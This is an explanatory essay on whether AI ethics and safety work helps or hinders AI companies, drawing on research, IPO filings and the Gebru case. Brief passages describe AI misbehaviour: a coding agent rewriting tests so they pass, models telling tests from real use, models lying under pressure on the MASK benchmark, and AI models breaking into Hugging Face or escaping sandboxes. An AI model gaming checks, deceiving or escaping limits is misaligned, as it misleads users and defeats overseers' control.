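# Do AI ethics and AI safety work against the AI industry's interests or with them?

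## What are AI ethics and AI safety work, and what do AI companies want?

AI ethics is work on the harms and injustices of AI systems in use, such as bias, loss of privacy, manipulation and unfair labour. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, employ people to do both. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Frontier companies also have to sell products and satisfy investors, and people disagree about whether ethics and safety work hinders or helps them in this.

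### The two fields

Both fields have older roots, in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates their formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when organisations started putting AI systems to practical use. Safety researchers first focused on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the worry behind this work to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic if nobody had solved alignment first.

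The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned that worry into five engineering problems. Two are avoiding harmful side effects and keeping a system reliable when the world differs from its training data. A third is reward hacking, where a model scores well on its training signal or test without doing the task as intended. The others are supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check, and letting a system experiment while it learns without causing damage.

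Ethics researchers focused on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, with particular attention to the people affected by automated decisions. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect that someone gave it the wrong objective. Ethics researchers, according to Roytburg and Miller, tend to suspect that the system is reproducing an old inequality at scale, and they ask whose interests the objective served.

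A bias audit is a typical piece of ethics work. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applicants. The auditor runs past borrowers with known repayment records through the model and compares, for each group, how often it would have rejected people who repaid. If the model wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers in one group and 20% in another, the bank has a problem it would miss if it looked only at overall accuracy. The audit is still incomplete, because the bank doesn't know whether the people it has always refused would have repaid.

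A typical AI safety task is testing a model for dangerous abilities. To find out whether a new model could help someone without training make a biological weapon, an evaluator might give novices harmless stand-in tasks, let half of them use the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, records that when companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons, several companies added safeguards and still released the models in 2025. The report also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability.

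Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, by the same count. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards a model must have if it has certain dangerous abilities. Most such commitments are voluntary.

AI ethics and AI safety research partly overlap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, all from before mid-July 2025. Topics such as facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision came up only in the ethics papers, while hidden "backdoors" in models and catastrophic risk came up only in the safety papers. But researchers in both fields want to know why a model produces the output it does, distrust the standard benchmarks, work on malicious use and weak governance, and try to get human values into machines. Some of the divisions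 between the fields seem arbitrary. For example, sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is listed as a safety problem and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics problem, though one flattering chatbot could easily produce both.

Even so, researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning that they neither engage seriously with the other field nor make a real attempt to combine the two. A language model did the scoring, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own initial judgements agreed with it only moderately, so the exact figure is unreliable. The overall pattern probably holds, because Roytburg and Miller found a similar one with a different method. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same field.

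This matters for any argument about profit, because a company can spend heavily on one field and neglect the other. Evidence that customers reward reliability, for example, does little to show whether they also reward fair treatment of the workers who label training data.

### Where the work happens

Inside AI companies, product teams build the filters, refusals and misuse monitoring that ship with a model, while research teams study alignment and test new models before release. Universities, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do ethics and safety work. Some outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, test a developer's models or check its safety practices.

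The contributors to the review by Bengio and colleagues are a fair cross-section of the field. The writers came from institutions including Oxford, Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The UK institute helped run the secretariat, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition left them out of its scope.

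These places overlap. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists posts at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. Ethics researchers have had two large peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found none devoted only to safety, so they collected many of the safety papers they studied from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

### What the companies want

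The money going into AI puts pressure on everything else. Mills (2026), citing Goldman Sachs, reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years. That matches the work of Lee and Greenbaum (2026), who work at the bank and calculated in *Tracking Trillions* that about $7.6 trillion will be spent on chips, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031. In their baseline, annual spending rises from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion.

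Lee and Greenbaum are more careful with the number than the people who quote it, and call their work a scenario framework rather than a forecast. They started with Wall Street's estimates of future sales at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and worked out the buildings and electricity those chips would need. If the sales estimates are too optimistic, the total will be too. Changing the assumed working life of a chip can also move the total by hundreds of billions of dollars. The near-term figures look solid, though. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), which uses a different method, puts worldwide AI investment this year at about $1 trillion, including $581 billion in the United States.

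Much of that spending comes from the large cloud companies, which rent computing power to the frontier companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion that it had raised from investors. To cover the difference, Anthropic would need a great deal of revenue, much more money from investors, or both.

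AI developers have begun raising money from public investors. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. This broke the record for the largest IPO, set in June by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and raised about $75 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the end of the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion. OpenAI has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It has also cut the amount it is seeking in the meantime from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

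Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, most of the company's sales come from business customers. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) that sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own projections for the quarter. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to release its next model on time.

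AI companies therefore have a separate motive to move fast. Mills describes them as under pressure to keep offering better models, both to justify their valuations and to stop customers switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. Safety work can slow them down. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, speed or money that a developer loses by making a model safer, and a developer that accepts this loss alone may fall behind. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Economists would recognise this as a race in which every company might prefer a slower pace but none will slow down first.

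Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to consider more than its stockholders. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors decide how much weight to give each. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors, while the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors might value the stock lower because of the company's legal form. That may be why Mowshowitz found Anthropic playing down to investors how much it would really sacrifice for safety.

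Companies also want talented researchers, some of whom have moral concerns about the work. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since been invited to speak to current employees about his research. He told Mills that employees continually discuss whether to stop and whether "we" are "the good guys". He is a committed critic, so his account of the mood isn't neutral. Still, a company will have trouble recruiting if its own researchers think it is reckless.

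Taking an ethical stand can hurt or help a company's reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the courts rule, and could drive customers away. The refusal presumably impresses other customers.

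Finally, companies want a say in the rules. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on such money. Companies spend much less on direct lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% on a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Some of the companies want more oversight, so neither total measures opposition to safety rules.

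### Who bears the cost

When a household buys cheap, damp firewood, the merchant makes a sale and the household saves money, but the family next door breathes the smoke. Economists call the smoke an externality, which here means a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, so the seller has little reason to avoid it. Clean air in the street is a public good because nobody can stop a neighbour from breathing it, and one person's breathing leaves no less for the rest. Every household is therefore tempted to let the others buy the cleaner stove.

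An AI company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reported. Anthropic can't lose more than it is worth, which was about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, so others would bear any damage beyond that. AI companies can also benefit from safety research they didn't fund, because once a laboratory publishes a good method for catching a misbehaving model, its competitors can use it for free.

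On the counterweight view, ethics and safety work matters mainly when it opposes commercial incentives, so it needs its own power or independence. Roytburg and Miller lean toward this view, arguing that profit depends more directly on what a system can do than on how restrained it is.

People who hold the product-quality view reply that safer and more ethical AI is better AI, and that it is more profitable in the long run. Customers abandon a product that leaks their secrets or makes things up, and a company that causes harm can end up in court.

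Another charge is that companies use the work as cover, also called ethics washing, to look good or hold off regulation without changing their conduct. Someone can make this charge and still think the research itself is excellent.

These camps talk past each other partly because they conflate three questions: whether safety is profitable for a company, whether it is profitable enough for companies to provide as much as society needs, and who pays for the rest.

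An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a company can buy a round of safety testing for $10 million and expects it to save $15 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The company will buy it without prompting, so the product-quality view is right about that round. A second round also costs $10 million, but it would save the company only $4 million while sparing outsiders $50 million in harm. Society should want this round badly, but the company would lose $6 million by paying for it, and evidence that the first round is profitable doesn't change that. Either someone else has to cover the $6 million or a law has to make the company cover it. The money could come from taxpayers, from donors, or from customers through higher prices if every competitor faces the same rule. Otherwise, outsiders suffer the $50 million in harm.

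## Why do some say ethics work must be a counterweight to commercial incentives?

In the invented example of safety testing, the second round mostly protects outsiders, so a manager who answers to investors will probably skip it. People who hold the counterweight view think AI companies face many decisions like this, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some harms are profitable: a company earns more by causing them than it would by preventing them.
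2. The people who suffer are often not customers, so they can't take their money elsewhere. When a model wrongly rejects a good borrower, the developer's customer is the bank.
3. Companies judge managers on growth, which means launches, revenue and users. A manager who gives up growth to prevent a harm may damage their own career.
4. Such harms will therefore go ahead unless somebody with no stake in growth can say no.

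The conclusion also depends on the law not already preventing these harms. If fines made them unprofitable, nobody would have to veto anything. The premises are only about some harms, so plenty of ethics work could still be profitable.

### What a counterweight would need

A company that accepts this argument might hire someone to say no. If she can only advise, the decision stays with a product manager whose promotion depends on the launch, so she needs a veto over releases, or at least a formal say in them.

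She also needs evidence, and a budget of her own to gather it. Testing a model for bias takes staff time, and fixing the bias may take a new dataset. If the product team pays for this work, the team she is checking decides how closely she can look.

Executives could still overrule an ethics officer who has a veto, which is easier if nobody outside the company hears about it. If she is free to publish, regulators and the people at risk can learn what she found. She also needs protection from dismissal, because otherwise executives could fire her after her first veto.

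However, someone with no stake in growth may block too much, because she loses nothing when a useful product never appears. That is a reason to let a board overrule her, provided the board has to put its reasons on record.

### Ethics owners

For their influential paper *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people they called "ethics owners" at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most had formal responsibility for ethics. One said that companies reward staff for revenue, launches and clicks. Another said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

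Metcalf and colleagues accepted that the ethics owners were sincere, but worried that companies would turn ethics into things they already knew how to do, such as checklists, software packages and estimates of legal risk. Ethics owners felt pressure to propose only what wouldn't hurt profits, and some said cynically that market success matters more than ethics.

A procedure can even make matters worse. Metcalf and colleagues drew on Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures conscientiously and gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. An AI company could similarly approve one tolerable risk after another until a product launch goes badly wrong.

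*Owning Ethics* stops short of calling for a veto, and it acknowledges that success is hard to tell from failure. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so researchers are unlikely to hear about it when an ethics owner stops something terrible. Studies of this kind may therefore make ethics staff look weaker than they are.

### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

The argument became widely known through Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a prominent study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of color. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had forced her out. The dispute was over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) pointed out that these models were key to Google's business.

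Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both sides' accounts. In an email to colleagues, Gebru wrote that she had warned the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. She said that for two months the policy staff only asked for updates, and that a manager then called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She couldn't find out who had objected. Her own manager could only read her a confidential document, and she said Google ignored her detailed reply.

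Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that Google required two weeks for review but had received the paper a day before the deadline, and that it was submitted before reviewers had responded. He said the reviewers found that it ignored newer research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone consulted, and said she would otherwise leave and agree on an end date. Dean wrote that Google accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

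The two accounts agree on the most important facts. Managers at a company with a commercial interest in language models decided that a paper about the models' risks should not appear, and its author didn't know who had judged it. Dean may have been right about the missing references, but those are usually a reason to revise a paper, and he doesn't explain in his email why revision wasn't enough.

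The dispute was about more than suppressed research. Much of Gebru's email was about how Google treated women and Black employees, and she urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nobody was accountable for the results. Google reportedly objected to the email itself as unfit for a manager. Gebru advised looking for pressure from outside the company.

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to an MIT Technology Review (2020) article based on her account, but Google did not reinstate her. In February 2021 her former co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, said Google had fired her too, according to Fortune (2021). A third member of the team, Alex Hanna, resigned a year later to join Gebru at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In her resignation letter, published by the Tech Workers Coalition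 as *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022), Hanna praised the team as one of the most inclusive she had known, "in spite of the culture of Google".

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) compared the technology industry's hold on AI research with the US military's hold on science during the Cold War, when dissenting researchers faced punishment. She argued that because AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control, those companies can shape what anyone knows about it, and critics at universities are vulnerable too. If she is right, freedom to publish inside Google would not be enough. Her claim that AI's advances did not come from a fundamental scientific breakthrough is more debatable, but her worry about who controls the computers doesn't depend on it.

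In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Green calls technology ethics in practice "vague and toothless" and too focused on individual engineers, and argues that the real dispute is over who decides what "ethics" covers. The list of powers above omits the power to make that decision. A team could hold a veto over biased models and still have no say in whether the company should sell surveillance software at all.

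### What ethics staff report

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied the day-to-day work of AI ethics staff. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, though four were machine-learning staff without an ethics focus. Many others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It's hard to know how this biases the results, since people who were barred from talking may have had the worst experiences, but people who were content may have had little reason to take part.

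The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they lacked authority and had to rely on persuasion. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", learned each team's jargon and introduced herself with "I'm here to help you make a better product." A man who worked in trust and safety found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another interviewee described needing engineers' help but trying not to ask for it too often.

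Launch dates were the first of three obstacles for ethics workers. Teams often came to them after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. One former engineer said that no vice president would back an ethics team that was holding up a product.

Performance targets were another obstacle to ethics work. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down, but he never saw any. Even if he had, a company that acts only on such proof will allow every harm that is profitable, as those who call for a counterweight predict.

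Constant reorganisation also broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues separately asked ten product managers at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team at their company.

A later review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), partly revises this picture. It covers 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. ("Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for ethics work.) Before about 2022, testing for unfairness mostly depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, regular testing and oversight committees. Some companies now consider good documentation when they judge employees' performance,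 which would remove some of the trouble with targets.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff met resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. That count doesn't measure the share of companies with the problem, because most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which makes the unflattering result a little more persuasive.

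Smaller recent studies report similar findings. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a shift from volunteers to assigned staff, with continued pushback from leadership. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) found moral fatigue among practitioners, with extra strain on women and racial minorities whose teams expected them to speak for fairness.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which drew on interviews with product managers about generative AI, complicates the argument's third premise. The managers lacked incentives to act, but they were also unsure what to do and assumed another team was handling it. So some harms may occur without anyone choosing growth over safety. This is still a reason to give a named person the power to stop a release, though clearer instructions might fix part of the problem more easily.

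### Do people who say no get bypassed?

Many practitioners would reply that opposition is a poor way to get things done. A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that people will ignore a roadblock that adds no value, "because they don't have to". Ali's interviewees had their best experiences when they joined a project early and could shape its design. Google has tried something similar with workshops for its teams. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from 70 of these workshops and treats trust as central. Lange, Keeling and their colleagues all worked at Google or Google DeepMind during at least part of the research, so they know the setting well but aren't neutral about it.

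As the research leader's last few words suggest, people bypass ethics staff because they can. Ali's interviewees pointed to privacy and security, where checks are more formal. A few worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. Under that system, the ethics worker can help early on and the committee can still refuse approval later.

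Persuasion also fails in the cases the counterweight view is about. Several interviewees recalled a problem best solved by leaving AI out of the feature, which is hard to sell to an AI team as a better product. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often appeal to long-term profit to win over their leaders, but that many fear this produces only surface compliance. The objection does show that a veto will work badly on its own, but not that friendly staff can do without one.

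### Can employees check their employer?

A harder objection is that no company can judge itself impartially. It pays the ethics staff, decides what they work on and can dismiss them. Some also own its shares, as three of the Google workshop study's authors disclosed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research showing that groups behave more dishonestly when they share the reward, and suggests that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Employees might then keep quiet without anyone telling them to.

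Defenders of internal checks can answer that outsiders often don't know where to look. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and found that over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. The word "whistleblower" usually means an insider, which partly explains the figure, but it still shows that insiders have the information. Whistleblowing harmed their career prospects in 43–57% of cases, and they tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies as their cases went on.

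Better protection for staff who raise concerns would help, up to a point. Some US government agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have formal channels for staff who disagree with a decision. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), fear of retaliation has often kept people from using these channels, and retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. Employees of AI companies may have less protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer invited staff to raise concerns but guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that whistleblower protections were generally weaker for private-sector employees, who build most of the leading models.

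Employees can also act together, which makes it harder to single anyone out. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) documented 150 collective actions by technology workers and described several successful campaigns. But the Google petition shows that employees can fail even when many of them act together.

Moving the critics outside the company doesn't solve the problem by itself, either. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An independent auditor is no better placed than an employee if the company can ignore both. This is why Ali's interviewees wanted regulation, preferably with fines, despite worrying that lawmakers would write crude rules. A law also helps critics inside the company, because it is easier to tell a product manager that a launch is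 illegal than to persuade them that it is unfair.

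## Why do others say safety and ethics make a better product and pay in the long run?

Many people in the industry believe literally what the ethics worker told engineers to get a hearing, "I'm here to help you make a better product." In this view, an unsafe model is mostly a bad model, because it ignores instructions, makes things up or deletes files it should have left alone. Customers dislike this, so a company that wants their money will fix it even if nobody on the staff has a veto.

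### A model that does what people ask

The best historical evidence for this view is InstructGPT, a set of models OpenAI built in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word in internet text, where a question often isn't followed by an answer. If a user typed a quiz question, such a model might produce more quiz questions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to make GPT-3 more useful with the help of about 40 contractors. They worked in three steps:

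1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 then trained on about 13,000 requests of this kind, learning to imitate the answers.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 requests to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
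3. The language model answered about 31,000 more requests. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

The reward model gives each answer a numerical score. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

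Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included worked examples, but raters still chose InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

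So these raters found that a modest amount of alignment work improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size. The method came partly from safety research. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who both worked on InstructGPT, had earlier helped develop it on simulated robots and Atari games.

The ethical gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but it was not significantly better on two tests of bias. That may be because bias is hard to see in a single answer. A contractor ranking four replies to one request is much less able to notice it than an auditor comparing thousands of loan decisions. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had aligned the model with a particular group, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general. People whom an answer might harm had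 no say in the rankings.

### Defects, buyers and staff

Reward hacking is another flaw that customers can run into. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. The tests now pass, but the program is still broken. The customer will be annoyed when they find out, which gives the developer a commercial reason to train this behavior out of the model. Safety researchers want the same thing, because they worry about what a much more capable model might do to get a good score. But these interests overlap only for cheating that somebody discovers.

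Reliability matters most to businesses that want agents to do long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but it shows why a buyer might pay a lot for what looks like a small improvement. Business customers can also cut their use of a model fairly quickly, which gives them some power over its developer, although how much buyers reward safety is an empirical question.

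Being careful also helps a company recruit, since researchers who avoid reckless employers have skills it needs for its products too. These researchers are harder to fool than the public about how careful a company is.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 share prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, but that its precautions could also slow it down relative to rivals.

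In a prospectus, lawyers list every danger they can think of because investors can sue a company that hides a weakness, so a listed risk isn't a forecast. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, against 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Anthropic said its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models, but conceded that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. This could hardly happen if safety and product quality were the same thing, because a model with inadequate safeguards would not count as the best one.

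Taking a stance on safety can also hurt a company politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It might face investigations, or rules that officials don't apply to its rivals. The government could also treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff, so a stance that helps Anthropic recruit could make it harder to bring those recruits into the country. The company still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy. This is mild evidence that it either thinks the stance makes money overall or is willing to lose some money over it, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

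Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic treats alignment in its IPO filing mostly as an ordinary technical matter and plays down the danger because it wants to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus for everyone other than investors, because the existing one includes little about the risks to the public. An investor's document, like the product-quality view, deals with harm to outsiders mainly when it might come back to the company as a lawsuit, a new law or a lost customer.

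### Is safety an engineering problem?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sees much less tension than Anthropic does. In September 2026 he told CNBC that there is no need to think about capability and safety separately: "To me, it's the same thing." According to Anadolu Agency's *Nvidia CEO hopes rogue AI is ‘engineering problem,’ otherwise ‘not solvable’*, he said he believes that agents which escape their limits are an engineering problem, and that if they aren't, nobody can solve the problem. He made a similar case on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, arguing that AI is getting safer as it gets stronger because developers are putting the extra computing power into things like accuracy (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*).

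On the day of the CNBC interview, Nvidia launched a two-part safety product. OpenShell runs an agent in an isolated environment and limits which files, networks and passwords it can reach. Sentry runs outside that environment on Nvidia's chips, watches the agent, and can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An Nvidia vice president said the system could have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, points out that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, and also if everyone starts monitoring agents.

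The product supports Huang to some extent, since a large company is selling safety. But it deals with only part of the problem, because an agent with permission to edit a firm's accounts could falsify them without trying to leave its environment.

More importantly, the market doesn't solve every engineering problem. Huang compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. But it took legal limits on pollution to get American carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, in the 1970s, because exhaust is an externality, like the firewood smoke. Huang doesn't reject regulation outright, but he thinks it would be a shame to regulate a technology before people understand it.

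Leaders of other companies disagree with Huang about how well the engineering is going. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down so that alignment can catch up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to justify rapid progress. 商傳媒's *AI安全承諾成挑戰 產業巨頭對風險認知現分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports both views. Huang calls such warnings irresponsible and suspects "ulterior reasons". His interest in speed is at least as plain as their interest in caution, so it makes more sense to check whether capable models are safer than to weigh motives.

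### Do more capable models score as safer?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks that supposedly measure safety just measure how capable a model is.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. One mix accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so a single number could stand for general capability. On this measure, Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, while the smaller, older Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

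The researchers then ranked the models twice, by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the rankings matched. When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the rankings of five models agree except that the top two have swapped places, two models are off by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

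Ren and colleagues looked at two popular measures of alignment. In Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions. Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1% correlation with capability, and MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these "alignment" tests tracked capability about as closely as a typical capability test. The computing power used to train a model predicted its scores almost equally well.

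The finding that stronger models score as better aligned supports Huang less than it first seems to, because the tests measured whether people, or a model imitating their preferences, liked the answers, and people like clever answers. Ren and colleagues set out the argument that in practice such "alignment" is "business alignment", which means getting a model to do well at jobs like writing code and summarising documents. A company could train a bigger model, watch its alignment score go up and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

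The correlation might arise because richer developers both buy more computing power and do more alignment work. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 64.2% on MT-Bench even among base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. The study's models are old now, and a high correlation on these tests isn't evidence about other kinds of safety. Ren and colleagues note that a more capable system is less likely to cause an accident but could do more harm if someone misuses it.

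Later work suggests that honesty doesn't simply come with capability. For *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models neutral questions to establish their beliefs, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models answered more factual questions correctly but were no more honest, which a customer who tested only for accuracy would have missed.

### What does safety cost?

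Making a model safer often makes it worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax. In an early example, InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at some standard tasks after its training from human feedback, including answering questions about a passage and translating French. Ouyang and colleagues removed much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data while they adjusted the model, and raters liked the result just as much. People who think safety makes a better product can reasonably take this as a sign that the tax is often a temporary engineering problem.

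Safety training can still make a model less capable. For *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues took models that had learned to reason step by step and trained them to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but reasoned less well.

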